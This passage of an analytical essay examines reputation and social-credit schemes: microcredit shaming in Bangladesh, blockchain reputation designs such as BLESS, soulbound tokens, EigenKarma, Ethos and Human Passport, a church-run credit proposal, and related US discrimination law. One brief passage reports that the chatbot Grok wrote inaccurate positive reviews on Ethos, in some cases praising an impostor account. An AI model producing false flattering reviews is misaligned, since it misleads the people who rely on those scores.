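During fieldwork in rural Bangladesh in the late 1990s, the anthropologist Lamia Karim found much harsher methods, which she described in *Microfinance and Its Discontents* (2011). She studied borrowers from Grameen and three other large lenders. When a woman fell behind, members of her group scolded her or her husband in public. If she still didn't pay, they might take her cow, her chickens, her stored grain or the gold nose-ring that showed she was married. In the worst cases they broke up her house and sold the materials. Villagers already regarded losing a house this way as an extreme dishonour, and Karim argues that the lenders used existing ideas of shame to collect debts.

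The women who took the goods were mostly poor borrowers themselves. Loan officers urged them on, and they risked losing their own loans if the money was not found. A woman whose neighbours take her grain may have nobody to appeal to except the officer who encouraged them, whereas a Chinese court that seizes a debtor's property has to follow a procedure and leave a record that the debtor can challenge.

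Aminur Rahman, another anthropologist, studied Grameen borrowers in a village in the Tangail district in the 1990s. He found that men used most of the loans, while the women remained responsible for repaying them. Bank workers preferred female borrowers partly because they were easier to find and to shame. If staff held a man at the bank's office over a debt, few people would care, but the same treatment of a woman would disgrace her whole family.

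In group lending, a woman who has hidden her money and one whose child has fallen ill face the same weekly meeting and the same pressure from the group, because both have missed an instalment. A good neighbour would know the difference, and that knowledge is supposed to be the great advantage of local lending. But a neighbour who will lose her own loan either way has a strong reason to ignore what she knows.

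Defenders of microcredit reply that the alternative, a village moneylender, is often worse. Moneylenders can also seize a borrower's cow, and they commonly charged around 10 per cent a month, compared with Grameen's standard rate of 20 per cent a year. Syed Hashemi, Sidney Schuler and Ann Riley reported in 1996 that Bangladeshi women in credit programmes had more say in household decisions and more freedom to move about than women outside them. Fieldwork in a few villages can show that seizures happened, but not how often they happened among millions of borrowers.

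Grameen also says that its borrowers have never been legally liable for one another's debts. In the early 2000s it introduced more flexible rules that let a woman in difficulty reschedule her loan and pay smaller instalments. The change answers part of the criticism, and the worst accounts predate it. But the lack of legal liability did little to help a woman who lost her house, because her neighbours were acting to protect their next loans rather than to meet a legal obligation.

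## Technical designs for decentralised reputation

A woman in a Grameen group knows which of her neighbours pay their debts, but not who pays in the next village. Designers of decentralised schemes rely on software to combine this local knowledge so that strangers can use it.

### BLESS

In *Constructing Trustworthy and Safe Communities on a Blockchain-Enabled Social Credits System*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2018) proposed BLESS, a scheme for neighbourhoods. The four engineers, from Binghamton University in New York State, expected AI to take over many jobs and wanted to reward people for looking after one another. They also wanted to protect residents who speak out against powerful companies.

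Government agencies, firms and residents would add records to a shared blockchain once the system had checked their authorisation. For instance, a tax office might report unpaid tax, or a bank might report a missed repayment. "Certificated" rating organisations would write the scoring rules as smart contracts, programs that run automatically on the blockchain. Everyone on the network could read the records, rules and scores. Residents would gain points for caring for older people, teaching a class or volunteering as a firefighter, and lose them for harming community life. Those with low scores might lose some public benefits.

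BLESS is therefore closer to Meritown's scheme than to a time bank, except that residents could check the calculations. The rating organisations would decide how much an hour of babysitting is worth, but the design doesn't specify who would certify them.

The engineers planned to start with a time bank and student volunteers. In their example, Jenny cleans Mike's home for an hour. She earns the usual hour's credit, and Mike also gives her positive or negative points for her work. Xu and colleagues recognise that Mike might mark her down because he dislikes the way she talks. They propose collecting a huge number of ratings and designing an algorithm to produce fair scores from them. More ratings would help if each customer had a different prejudice, but if most of the neighbourhood looks down on Jenny's accent, they would only make her low score look more reliable.

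Residents would also have to stake points to make a public accusation. They would get back more than they staked if an investigation supported them, and lose the stake if their statement was false. If an accusation required 20 points and a successful accuser got 30 back, a resident would need more than a two-in-three chance of success to gain points on average. That would discourage malicious gossip, but it would also discourage a tenant who knows her landlord is lying and has no documents to prove it. The system would also need someone to investigate accusations, because a blockchain can't.

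### Whether BLESS can be anonymous and permanent

Xu and colleagues claim that blockchain records are both anonymous and tamper-proof. The claim that they are tamper-proof is mostly sound, because once many independent computers hold a copy of an entry, nobody can quietly change it. The claim of anonymity is much weaker. *Reputation in anonymous contexts* (Renaud, de Seta and Zhang, 2023) describes anonymity as a continuum, on which a person with a fixed nickname or private key is pseudonymous.

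Even if Jenny's account name is a string of random letters, Mike knows which account he paid for cleaning on Tuesday. If the same account later accuses a local employer of cheating its staff, he knows the accuser is Jenny and can tell others. Jenny could make the accusation from a new account, but it would have no reputation and no points to pay with. To build up a score she has to keep using the same account, which people like Mike can link to her.

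Permanent records make errors hard to correct. A blockchain can show that nobody has altered an entry, but not that the entry was true. If Mike records that Jenny stole his ring and then finds it, he can't delete the entry. He could add a second entry withdrawing the first, if the smart contract has a rule for ignoring withdrawn entries. If he refuses, someone else needs the power to overrule him, and that person or panel begins to resemble the central authority BLESS was supposed to avoid.

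Xu and colleagues describe no correction procedure. Even if they added one, the accusation would remain readable next to the correction. This would be particularly awkward in Europe, where people have a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected and, in many cases, to have data erased. Xu and colleagues, who are engineers, do call their idea preliminary and ask social scientists for help.

### Tokens that nobody can sell

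Many of these projects build on Ethereum, a blockchain that Vitalik Buterin co-founded. *Decentralized Society* (Ohlhaver, Weyl and Buterin, 2022) starts from the groups people belong to. Each person has an account, called a "Soul", holding "soulbound" tokens that the owner can't sell or give away. A university could issue one for a degree, an employer for a job and a church for membership. The issuer can revoke a token. Anyone can read the tokens, at least in the first version.

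There is no overall score, and each reader decides what the tokens mean. A lender might look at someone's work history and past loans, while an online club might check only which conferences they had attended. A loan would itself be a token, which stayed in the borrower's account until she repaid the loan and could then be replaced by proof of repayment. If she opened a new account to escape the debt, she would have no tokens to show the next lender. The tokens would serve much the same purpose as the certificates that Weber's Baptists took from one congregation to another.

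Ohlhaver and colleagues also hope the tokens will help people find partners for group loans, and cite Grameen as a model. They expect lenders and neighbours to help borrowers as well as fund them. That may happen, but Karim's fieldwork in Bangladesh suggests that people who depend on one another's repayments can also become harsh debt collectors.

If an account holds someone's degree, job history and credit record, losing access to it is a serious problem. Access depends on a private key, a secret code that nobody can reset. One existing remedy lets the owner choose several guardians in advance, a majority of whom can approve a new key. But guardians can die or fall out with the owner, and if they all know each other, they can conspire to take the account.

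Ohlhaver and colleagues would instead rely on the owner's communities to restore control of an account. Suppose Clara holds tokens from her employer, university, choir, church and allotment club. The system might pick three of the five at random and require approval from a member of at least two of those three. Those members would check that the request came from Clara, perhaps by meeting her. This also makes accounts hard to sell, because Clara could sell her key and then regain control through her communities.

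The exact rules still need to be worked out through experiments. Account recovery should be safest for people who belong to many separate groups, which leaves a carer who rarely gets out with the least protection. It could also make a tight-knit group harder to leave, since someone whose job, choir and friends all come through one church might have trouble recovering her account afterwards.

### Counting similar people for less

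In a Sybil attack, one person uses many accounts to vote many times. Ohlhaver and colleagues suggest comparing the tokens that voters hold. If a hundred accounts all hold the same few tokens, they may belong to one person, or to people with the same biases, so their votes should count for less than those of a hundred people with little in common.

They work this out for quadratic funding, in which a common pot tops up people's donations to a project. If person $i$ gives $c_i$, the top-up is proportional to

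$$\left(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\right)^2 - \sum_i c_i$$

If Anna, Boris and Clara each give 4 euros to a playground, and the pot can pay the top-up in full, the top-up is $(2+2+2)^2 - 12 = 24$ euros. If one donor gave all 12 euros, there would be no top-up. Because the same total earns a larger top-up when it comes from more donors, someone can increase the top-up by splitting a donation among fake accounts.

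If Anna and Boris work together, the simplest correction puts their gifts under the same square root, as if they were one donor:

$$\left(\sqrt{4+4} + \sqrt{4}\right)^2 - 12 \approx 11.3$$

The top-up falls by more than half. If only Anna and Boris had given, it would have fallen from 8 euros to nothing.

Most people belong to several groups, so the paper also defines a correlation score, the share of one person's groups that another person also belongs to. If Boris belongs to two groups and Clara to four, and they share one, Boris's correlation with Clara is 0.5 and Clara's with Boris is 0.25. One version of the formula uses these scores to weight each donor.

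In the paper's example, Abdu shares one group with Belle and another with Shou, who also belongs to a group that neither of the others is in. Abdu's donation gets a weight of 4/11, Belle's 9/11 and Shou's 10/11. Abdu's counts least because he has ties to both of the others, and both of his groups may already be taking his wishes into account. But the proposal is supposed to encourage cooperation across social divides, and people like Abdu often make that cooperation happen.

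Members can also get around the discount. They might refuse tokens that make them look similar to their allies, or a group might issue tokens and tell members to hide them. Conferences could sell attendance tokens to people who did not attend. Ohlhaver and colleagues admit that such gaming is a serious problem. Among other remedies, they suggest rewarding whistleblowers and having attendees vouch for one another, so that a cheat would have to bribe many people instead of one organiser.

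Another version of the formula uses past donations instead of the tokens. The more often two people have funded the same projects, the smaller the top-up their next joint donation attracts. Fake donors can still take money from the pot, but a maximum top-up for each pair limits how much.

### Who could misuse the tokens

Ohlhaver and colleagues warn that tokens could automate "redlining", or refusing services to a disfavoured group, and could help people target that group for attack. Governments could use them to restrict migration, and lenders could use them to find people to exploit. They reply that the system only has to be better than the alternatives, and that public records make discrimination easier to see and challenge. This is partly convincing, since a rejected tenant might be able to prove that a landlord refused everyone with a particular church's token, but she would still need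 housing while she argued her case.

The paper also warns that putting every token on a public blockchain would reveal too much. It suggests keeping the information elsewhere and storing only a hash of it on the blockchain. A hash is a kind of fingerprint that shows whether anyone has changed the original. People could also use zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. Clara, for example, could prove that she is over 18 and has a degree without giving her birthday or naming her university.

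A more elaborate proof would convince only the person it was meant for. Clara would prove to a landlord that she either has the required token or holds the landlord's private key. The landlord knows she doesn't have his key, so he believes her about the token. If he forwards the proof to an employer, the employer has no reason to believe it, because the landlord could have made it himself. This protects Clara better than a promise of confidentiality, but it doesn't stop the landlord from demanding the proof.

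Some tokens would be visible, or at least impossible to leave out of a proof, even if the owner objected. Examples include unpaid loans and complaints from business partners. Lenders have a good reason to want this, since borrowers would otherwise show only their successes. But an unfair complaint from a former partner would then stay on the owner's record until that partner agreed to revoke it.

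### EigenKarma

EigenKarma, a prototype built by volunteers, applies a similar idea to online forums. The software treats each upvote as a small sign of trust in the post's writer, and passes some of that trust on to the people the writer has upvoted. Each user sees scores based on their own position in this network, so the same person can have different scores for different users.

The mathematics is personalised PageRank, a variant of the method that Google first used to rank web pages. Person $j$'s score is

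$$r_j = (1-d)s_j + d\sum_i r_i w_{ij}$$

Here $s_j$ is 1 for the person whose view is being calculated and 0 for everyone else, and $w_{ij}$ is the share of person $i$'s upvotes that went to person $j$. The number $d$, between 0 and 1, sets how much trust people pass on, and the rest returns to the person whose view is being calculated.

Suppose Anna gives all her upvotes to Boris, who splits his equally between Anna and David. Clara and David upvote only each other. Let $d$ be 0.5. Starting from Anna, Boris's score is half of hers, while Anna's is 0.5 plus a quarter of Boris's. Her score is therefore 4/7 and his is 2/7. David gets a quarter of Boris's score plus half of Clara's, and Clara gets half of David's. Out of 100, the results are:

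| Member | Score starting from Anna | Score starting from Clara |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 57.1 | 0 |
| Boris | 28.6 | 0 |
| Clara | 4.8 | 66.7 |
| David | 9.5 | 33.3 |

Anna sees a score of 9.5 for David, while Clara sees 33.3, although his behaviour is the same. Clara sees no score for Anna or Boris because neither she nor David has upvoted them.

The method resists fake accounts well. A million strangers could upvote David without changing his score for Anna, because she trusts none of them. David could gain a little by upvoting a fake account that upvoted him back. This would give him 9.5 points in Anna's view, compared with 7.1 if none of the trust he passed on returned to him. A thousand such accounts would help no more than one, because he would have to split his upvotes among them. To gain much more, he would have to earn more trust from someone Anna trusts, or trick them into giving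 it.

The scores depend heavily on $d$, however. At 0.85, a common value for ranking web pages, Anna's scores would be about 31 for David and only 20 for Boris, even though Boris is the only person she has upvoted. Clara and David pass trust back and forth, so more of it builds up between them, and two colluders could do this on purpose.

EigenKarma also leaks information. If a new user upvotes only Anna, the scores they see for everyone else are exactly half the scores Anna sees. The newcomer can double the numbers to recover Anna's view of the whole group, including her high opinion of Boris, even if her list of upvotes is hidden. A stalker or fraudster could use this to find out whose word she relies on.

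New members have the opposite problem, because nobody can see them until someone upvotes them. This matters more if a forum uses the scores to decide who may post, or a charity uses them to choose whom to fund. EigenKarma's supporters have proposed both uses. The software would then probably start from a core team or a panel of experts. That group would determine everyone's score, so it would in effect be the operator. In early 2023 a few communities were trying out the prototype, mainly on the chat service Discord.

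### Ethos Network

Ethos Network, a reputation system for cryptocurrency traders, has been running since January 2025. In OpenSea's *In Conversation With Trevor Thompson from Ethos*, Ethos's co-founder describes traders who lost money after fake accounts made a worthless project look popular. Users can review one another or vouch for someone by staking money on them, and the system combines these reviews and stakes into a public score. Scores also appear on the social network X and the trading site OpenSea.

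Ethos scores people from 0 to 2,800, in five bands: "untrusted", "questionable", "neutral", "reputable" and "exemplary", according to *Scores*, its page for software developers. Anyone can look up a score by X username without logging in. People can have a score without joining, so Ethos is less voluntary than Sesame Credit was. According to *The 4 Mechanics of Onchain Credibility*, reviews by people with high scores count for more, and reviews by people with low scores hardly count. Unlike EigenKarma, Ethos shows every reader the same score for a given person.

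Users soon found ways to cheat. In *EIP-6*, a proposal that users approved, benwalther.eth complained of inaccurate positive reviews written by the AI chatbot Grok. In some, Grok praised the account ZacXBT as if it belonged to ZachXBT, a well-known investigator of crypto fraud. Reviewers now face a penalty if the person they praised votes the review down. The penalty helps when that person is honest, but someone who paid for fake praise won't vote it down.

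Others traded favourable reviews. Ethos already discounted most direct swaps, so groups began passing reviews around a circle, with Alice praising Bob, Bob praising Carol and Carol praising Alice. In March 2026, *EIP 14* (serpintaxt.ethos-labs.eth, 2026) proposed detecting circles of three and four people as well. By its calculation, a group that wants to give one person 100 undetected reviews would need 500 members, compared with 200 under the existing rule and 100 with no detection. This would be a real improvement if members are hard to find, but a much smaller one if one person can run 500 accounts and use AI to write the reviews.

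According to the proposal, circles can also form naturally among people who know only each other. Members of a village choir who sincerely praise one another would look much like a ring of cheats. To limit the harm, Ethos always counts a person's first ten reciprocal reviews, and each review from outside the circle allows one more to count. Still, someone with an excellent reputation in one small community would find it harder to get a high score than someone with weaker support in several communities.

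The same proposal would give more weight to staked money, which makes fraud more expensive but also favours people with rich friends. It lowers the maximum that reviews can add to a score from 540 points to 400, and raises the maximum for staked money from 280 to 390. The number of people vouching could add up to 300 points, rather than 270. Staked money would then account for about 36 per cent of the points available from these three sources, up from 26 per cent.

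According to Ethos's own disclosure, which Blockworks (2026) published in September, three of five keyholders can change the software and its most important settings, and a similar group can pause it. Token holders have no right to decide any of this, and the company has no plan to change the arrangement. This makes it hard to accept Thompson's claim to OpenSea that Ethos differs from a *Black Mirror* dystopia because no central authority controls it. Ethos has an operator, but it is more open than Sesame Credit because users vote on proposals and anybody can inspect how the score works.

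Some vouches may also reflect financial motives. Ethos rewards people for keeping money staked on others. Buyers in its September token sale, who used 1,404 digital wallets, must keep up their vouches to qualify for a guarantee covering 85 per cent of what they paid. A trader might therefore vouch for a near-stranger to protect her investment, and a reader could mistake the vouch for a character reference.

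### Human Passport

Human Passport checks only whether an account belongs to a real person who isn't also using other accounts. QuickNode's *Passport*, an entry in a directory of software tools, lists it as having more than 2 million users. Users collect "stamps" by passing separate tests based on, for example, a phone number, a government identity document or a history of blockchain transactions. According to Human Passport (2026), the system adds up the stamps to produce a score, and organisations usually set a pass mark of 20, though they can choose their own.

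Because the scheme combines many checks, the others still work if criminals learn to fake one stamp or people in some countries can't get it. A user can also prove that she passed an identity check without showing the organisation her documents. The scheme doesn't judge whether she is honest or a good neighbour, so it avoids most of the difficulties with BLESS.

Proof-of-personhood checks can't detect when a real person is acting for someone else. Ohlhaver and colleagues point out that a cheat can pay people with no interest in a project to sign up and hand over their share. Stricter checks would raise the price of such helpers, but would also exclude more honest people who lack the right documents.

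Many organisations issue the evidence behind the stamps, but the company decides how much each stamp counts. In January 2026, Human Passport's *Stamp re-weight* (2026) announced new values and the retirement of stamps from two other identity projects, BrightID and Idena. Someone who relied on those stamps could fall below a pass mark when the stamps expired, without having done anything wrong.

### When a score keeps people out

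Human Passport's main purpose is to control access. human.tech's *Protecting Incentivized Testnets from Bots and Sybils with Human Passport* describes projects that admit only users above a chosen score, to stop bots from collecting rewards meant for people. A person who scores too low may miss out on a small payment or a chance to test new software.

Other projects have used scores that measure popularity and past activity. According to ChainCatcher, the blockchain company MegaETH screened buyers for a sale of its tokens. Applicants who agreed not to resell immediately had to reach a minimum on at least one of three measures: social media activity, blockchain activity and involvement with MegaETH. The company accepted about 29.4 per cent of these applicants, or roughly 1,000 addresses, so it turned away about 2,400. Missing a speculative investment isn't a great hardship, but the same method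 would be far more worrying if landlords or employers adopted it.

Thompson hopes that a high Ethos score will bring similar advantages, such as early access to deals and more visibility online. He also mentions hiring and freelance work. Using the score in hiring would be spillover, because an employer would be relying partly on how much money an applicant's friends had staked on her.

### False accusations

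Most designers have put more effort into preventing fake praise than fake blame. On Ethos, a user can accuse someone of serious misconduct and ask for a "slash", which cuts the person's score or takes some of their staked money. blocmates' *A Beginners Guide to Ethos Network* describes a 24-hour lock on the accused person's stake, followed by a vote, with a penalty for the accuser if the accusation fails. The penalty should deter some lies, but the vote depends on what other users believe, so a popular trader may have an advantage over the person she cheated.

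Users also approved a rule, proposed by benwalther.eth in *EIP-3.1*, that punishes supporters. Anyone who has positively reviewed a person who later gets slashed loses 10 per cent of the amount that person lost, so a 200-point penalty takes 20 points from each of those reviewers. This gives people a reason to be careful about whom they praise, but it may also lead them to withdraw their praise as soon as they hear of an accusation, when an innocent person most needs it.

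Ethos lets people bet on reputations by buying "trust" or "distrust" in a profile. Someone who has bought distrust can make money when others start to doubt the profile's owner, which gives the buyer a motive to spread rumours. A separate tool, RNWY's *KairosAgent*, lets users with good scores submit anonymous reviews and slashes. A victim of fraud may need anonymity to speak safely, but a trader who doesn't know who is accusing her can't point out that the accuser is a competitor.

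*The Glory System*, a proposal on an online forum, would let members destroy other people's points by giving up at least two of their own for every one destroyed. Its author hoped that attacks would therefore take too many points to carry out without wide support. One commenter replied that punishment without written rules would lead to witch hunts and conformity. The requirement also does little to restrain a long-standing member with thousands of points who wants to silence a newcomer with ten.

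### The difficulty of forgetting

Software can easily give old records less weight. Chard (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, describes Cairn, a system in which AI agents rate the websites and tools they use, and old ratings fade. He tested it against simulated liars and colluders. Cairn uses a version of the Beta model, which in its simplest form gives a score of

$$\frac{g+1}{g+b+2}$$

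where $g$ is the number of good ratings and $b$ the number of bad ones. Someone with no ratings has a score of 0.5, and a single complaint lowers it to 0.33. If a complaint loses half its weight every year, the score rises to 0.4 after one year and 0.44 after two. An old mistake gradually stops mattering, even if nobody agrees to withdraw the complaint. Good ratings fade too, so people have to keep earning them.

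This would suit a neighbourhood scheme quite well, provided that serious complaints faded more slowly than trivial ones. But fading changes only how the score is calculated. Human Passport's stamps expire, and the issuer of a soulbound token can cancel it, yet earlier entries on a public blockchain remain publicly readable. That permanence would preserve a false accusation against a freelance writer, although Thompson told OpenSea that it would help freelance writers prove their authorship after a website closed.

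Ohlhaver and colleagues deliberately make it hard for people to start again with a new account, because a borrower could otherwise abandon her debts along with her old one. Credit China normally removes even a serious record within three years, but on a public blockchain, a landlord could still read a complaint ten years after it stopped affecting the tenant's score.

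## Proposals for church-run credit and the law they would meet

In *The Great Transition*, Jordan Hall, a technology entrepreneur who converted to Christianity a few years ago, proposes a network of small businesses, based in churches and run with the help of AI, which he calls the "Divine Economy". He would start with people who already trust each other, whereas software designers have tried to build trust between strangers.

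The essay is undated but probably appeared in early 2026. Hall discussed the "Great Transition" on the theology podcast Deep Talks on 3 March, in *The AI Apocalypse is Here* (2026), and forum members were debating the essay by 1 May.

### The Divine Economy

Hall argues that big companies outcompeted small ones in the twentieth century because they could afford specialists and could copy a good idea to every branch. They were also cheaper for investors to assess than thousands of small firms. He thinks AI now gives small firms the same advantages.

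A new member of the network would first tell an open-source AI system what they wanted to build. The system would assemble a team of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) to handle accounting, marketing and basic legal work. Other churchgoers would help the newcomer work out their vocation, which for Hall means what God made them for. Members would commit to living out that vocation and to contributing something useful to the network.

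The agents running the business would produce what Hall calls "trace data", such as records of its income, costs and customer numbers. Investors' own agents would search these records. In Hall's example, a 25-year-old church member starts a window-washing business. After eighteen months the data shows growing revenue, loyal customers and careful spending, and he wants $10,000 to expand. An investor's agent finds him, the investor reviews the evidence, and the church community supplies "relational context". The investor then commits the money by clicking a button.

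Hall would have churches host such a network instead of a commercial platform, the obvious choice. He argues that platforms provide tools in exchange for rent and data, and that their interests diverge from their users' once they are large. Churchgoers already know one another as neighbours and parents as well as traders, share ideas about honesty, and expect their church to be there in twenty years. Elders are also supposed to help members find their vocation, so they could look after the network as part of their existing work.

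### What would take the place of a score

Hall doesn't call this social credit or propose a score. But an investor's agent needs search criteria, which would work like the cut-off between two bands. If the agent looks for businesses that keep 80 per cent of their customers, a window washer who keeps 79 per cent won't come up, and he may never find out because nobody has turned him down.

Members could also use the trace data to judge whether someone would be a reliable employee, which goes beyond assessing a business for a loan. With a poor record, the window washer could miss out on a job as well as the $10,000.

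The elders' role is vaguer. Hall wants their oversight to be "light enough to preserve autonomy, heavy enough to catch defection and distress". He doesn't define defection, explain what the elders would do about it or describe any way to appeal. "Relational context" could mean that the window washer is known to pay his debts or that he has stopped attending church.

Suppose the window washer asks an elder for help because he has been gambling. An investor would want to know. If the elder passes it on, the window washer loses the loan and other members learn to keep their troubles to themselves. If the elder stays silent, the investor's "context" leaves out the most important fact. Hall could keep pastoral conversations out of lending decisions, but he would lose some of the knowledge that made him choose the church.

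The financial part of the plan is easier to defend. A bank may decide that a $10,000 loan is not worth the cost of assessing, but lenders in the network could check whether businesses with similar records had repaid their loans.

### Objections from readers

Several readers who commented on Hall's essay asked which church he meant. The question is partly practical, because someone would have to decide whether a Catholic parish, a Mormon ward and a new congregation in a shopping centre could all join, and whoever decided would start to look like an operator. Another reader thought the closeness that makes members trust a church would also make it hard to extend the network across religions.

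One commenter wrote that many young women distrust churches because of sexual abuse and cover-ups. Another replied that most congregations have more women than men. Both can be true, since older women may stay while younger ones leave, and a woman may attend a church without trusting its elders with her accounts.

A reader who had cleaned windows for a living asked what would happen if so many people entered the trade that prices fell and they couldn't repay their loans. The network might make this more likely. If a town spends $200,000 a year on window washing, four businesses can take in $50,000 each, but eight would average $25,000. Investors' agents that all look for the same signs of success could easily fund all eight. Hall also wants every improvement to spread through the network, so a window washer who found a better method would soon lose the advantage.

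Another commenter asked how the network would deal with people who fake trustworthiness. Hall expects community trust to reduce fraud, but it can also help a fraudster. Type Investigations' *God Told Them to Sell Crypto. Their Investors Lost Everything* (2026) describes Eli and Kaitlyn Regalado, a Colorado couple who preached online and in their living room. In 2021 they came to believe that God wanted them to sell a little-known cryptocurrency to fellow Christians. A source quoted in Religion Unplugged's *From Trump To $JESUS Coin* thought that insular churches whose members trust each other were easy to prey on. Trace data would help if it came from bank records, but much less if the business owner could edit it.

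The longest criticism is in *Jordan Hall & The Great Transition*, a discussion on the Second Renaissance forum. One contributor called Hall's vision a "sorting mechanism" that would suit capable, religious people and leave everyone else in an economy that Hall describes as dying. The contributor said it would do little for people who are ill, disabled or caring for relatives, and argued that if AI makes small firms competitive, worker cooperatives or town-owned businesses could benefit as much as churches.

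Another member replied that Hall was promoting his own idea and had no duty to promote other people's. That is reasonable. The criticism also slightly overstates the entry requirements, because Hall's design includes places for employees and tradespeople. But Hall claims that his design follows from what AI is doing to the economy, and other plausible designs weaken that claim.

### Coins for reading the Bible

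Hall would not pay anyone to pray, but two projects in 2017 planned to pay for religious conduct. One was Christ Coin, a cryptocurrency from the Christian company Life Change. According to its launch announcement, Religion News Service's *Christ Coin Launches as First Faith-Based Cryptocurrency* (2017), people could earn coins by volunteering, joining small groups, posting content and reading the Bible. Christian Today's *Cash for godliness* also lists streaming Christian music, watching sermons and liking Christian posts. Users could keep the money or give it to a church.

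Co-founder Emmanuel Ogunjumo told Baptist News Global that an American might at first earn $300 or $500 a year. He thought an extra dollar a day would matter far more to someone in a poor country. He also welcomed users who weren't Christians, because they would be reading the Bible. But a coin is worth money only if somebody will buy it, so if a million people had each earned $300 a year and wanted to spend it, buyers would have had to pay $300 million a year for their coins.

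Christian Today worried that payment "messes with one's motives", and compared the coins to medieval indulgences in reverse, with users receiving cash for godliness. The company defended the rewards as encouragement to continue towards "spiritual enrichment". That may have been true for some users, since a person who opens the Bible for a few cents could become interested in it. But the payments would still make the record useless as evidence of devotion, because bored and devout users would earn the same coins.

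Christ Coin's platform reached a trial version. According to Cryptonews' *Say Your Prayers and Earn BTC*, it in effect rewarded people for scrolling through the Bible. What happened to it later is unclear.

The Lotos Network, founded by Anton Doos, planned something similar for Buddhists. Bitcoin Magazine's *Bad Karma* reported that students would buy "Karma Tokens" to pay for classes and earn bonus tokens by meditating, with more for regular practice. Teachers would earn tokens for producing content, keeping students and recruiting new ones.

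Doos mainly wanted to fight corruption by letting donors see where their money went. He also told The Memo, in *Buddhists launch digital currency to banish corruption from religion*, that people who collected and used the tokens were "in compliance with the Noble Path", the Buddha's guide to right living. The tokens could also be used to measure a temple's reputation. Since students could buy them, a temple with rich students would have seemed more reputable than one with poor students.

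Reddit users objected that people would meditate to make money instead of seeking liberation, and some suspected a scam. Lotos then stopped its fundraising campaign and decided to describe itself as "secular meditation". The project seems to have produced little beyond its founding document, and its website eventually closed.

Gizmodo's *The Word of God Now Comes With Bitcoin Rewards* (2026) describes a later, smaller version of the idea, an app called Orange Bible that pays tiny amounts of bitcoin to people who read scripture every day. Bitcoin already has buyers, so the app avoids Christ Coin's problem of creating a market for a new coin. But subscribers who pay $8.99 a month earn three times as much per session, so rewards depend on payment as well as reading.

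### A certificate of good standing

None of these coins was used to decide who could rent a flat. Suppose an American congregation gives a yearly certificate to members who attend most Sundays and have no criminal convictions. Members who own businesses favour certificate holders when they hire, lend, rent out homes and sell goods. Ruth can't get a certificate because she worships elsewhere, though she has no convictions, and Tom can't because he was convicted of theft fifteen years ago, though he attends every week.

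Federal law treats the congregation and the businesses very differently:

| Use of the certificate | By the congregation itself | By a member's business |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Allowed | Generally illegal with 15 or more employees |
| Housing | Allowed in non-commercial housing | Generally illegal, except for some small owners |
| Lending | Allowed in a non-profit fund for members | Illegal for regular lenders |
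| Sales | Federal law rarely applies | Depends on the type of business |

**Hiring.** Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans religious discrimination by employers with at least 15 employees, and it defines religion to include practice as well as belief. A member's bakery with 20 staff would break the law if it rejected Ruth for lacking the certificate. The congregation could refuse her a job, even as a cleaner, under the exemption that the Supreme Court upheld in Arthur Mayson's case. Courts have usually refused to extend this exemption to ordinary companies with devout owners. In 1988 a federal appeals court ruled that Townley, a manufacturer whose owners ran it as a Christian business, had to excuse an atheist employee from its compulsory religious services.

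The bakery might instead rely on the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, which restricts federal laws that substantially burden religious practice. In 2023 another appeals court used the Act to protect Braidwood Management, a Texas company with a Christian owner, from Title VII's rules on sexual orientation and gender identity. The baker would have to show that employing Ruth on equal terms burdened his religion, which would be hard if he already employed people from other churches.

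Many of the businesses Hall has in mind would have fewer than 15 employees, so Title VII wouldn't apply to them. But many states have their own laws for smaller employers.

Title VII could also apply when the congregation helps other employers hire. The law counts anyone who regularly finds workers for employers as an employment agency, even if they do it for free. A church office that sent only certificate holders to members' firms might count as one, and the church's exemption for hiring its own staff would probably not protect it. The same could be true of whoever ran the job-matching part of Hall's network.

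Tom's case is different because a rule about convictions isn't religious. Such a rule can still be illegal if it excludes far more people of one race and has too little to do with the job. In 1975 an appeals court ruled against the Missouri Pacific Railroad, which refused to employ anyone convicted of more than a minor traffic offence. It had turned away Buck Green, a Black applicant for a clerk's job who had been to prison for refusing military service. A presidential order in April 2025 told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but workers can still sue.

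**Housing.** The Fair Housing Act of 1968 bans religious discrimination by most landlords and sellers. Religious organisations may prefer people of their own religion in homes they run non-commercially, as long as the religion doesn't restrict membership by race, colour or national origin. The congregation could therefore keep a few cheap flats for its members, but a member who owned a large apartment block couldn't reject Ruth for lacking a certificate.

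A landlord who lives in a building with no more than four homes could choose a certificate holder over an applicant without one, as could some owners who rent out or sell a single-family house without an agent. Even these owners may not advertise the preference. A church newsletter that listed landlords who favour certificate holders would probably break the law, although some of them could legally act on the preference in private. Members also couldn't avoid the Act by promising to sell their houses only to one another.

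The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 now bans lenders from discriminating by religion in both personal and business loans. But a non-profit organisation may run a credit assistance programme for its members, so the congregation could lend to certificate holders from its own fund and refuse Ruth. American law also allows credit unions (banks owned by their customers) that serve a single church.

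That exemption doesn't cover a member who regularly lends money for profit. Someone who makes a single loan to a friend probably isn't a "creditor" under the Act. Federal rules have also applied the ban on discrimination to people who regularly refer borrowers to lenders, so a congregation that sent certificate holders to a commercial lender could be liable along with the lender.

Hall doesn't say whether the window washer's $10,000 is a loan or an investment for a share of the profits. The Act covers only credit, so an investor who bought a share of the business could probably prefer church members. If the money is a loan, a regular lender who turns the window washer down must be able to give specific reasons, and citing the elders' doubts would not be specific enough.

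**Sales.** Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans religious discrimination in restaurants, hotels, petrol stations and places of entertainment, but not in most ordinary shops. A member's café therefore shouldn't charge Ruth more than it charges a certificate holder, though federal law might allow a hardware shop to do so. Most states have broader laws, so whether the hardware shop can charge her more depends on where it is.

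Even a small discount can lead to a dispute. Mary's Gourmet Diner in North Carolina used to give some customers 15 per cent off for praying or pausing quietly before they ate. It ended the practice in 2014, without a court ruling, after the Freedom From Religion Foundation, which campaigns for the separation of church and state, complained that the discount was illegal.

### Whether the congregation would be a credit bureau

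China's first social credit researchers began with the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers much more than loan histories. It defines a consumer report as a communication from a consumer reporting agency about someone's creditworthiness, character, "general reputation", personal characteristics or mode of living. The communication counts only if someone uses the information, or expects to use it, to help decide whether the person qualifies for personal credit, insurance, a job or certain other things, such as a tenancy. The certificate fits most of this definition.

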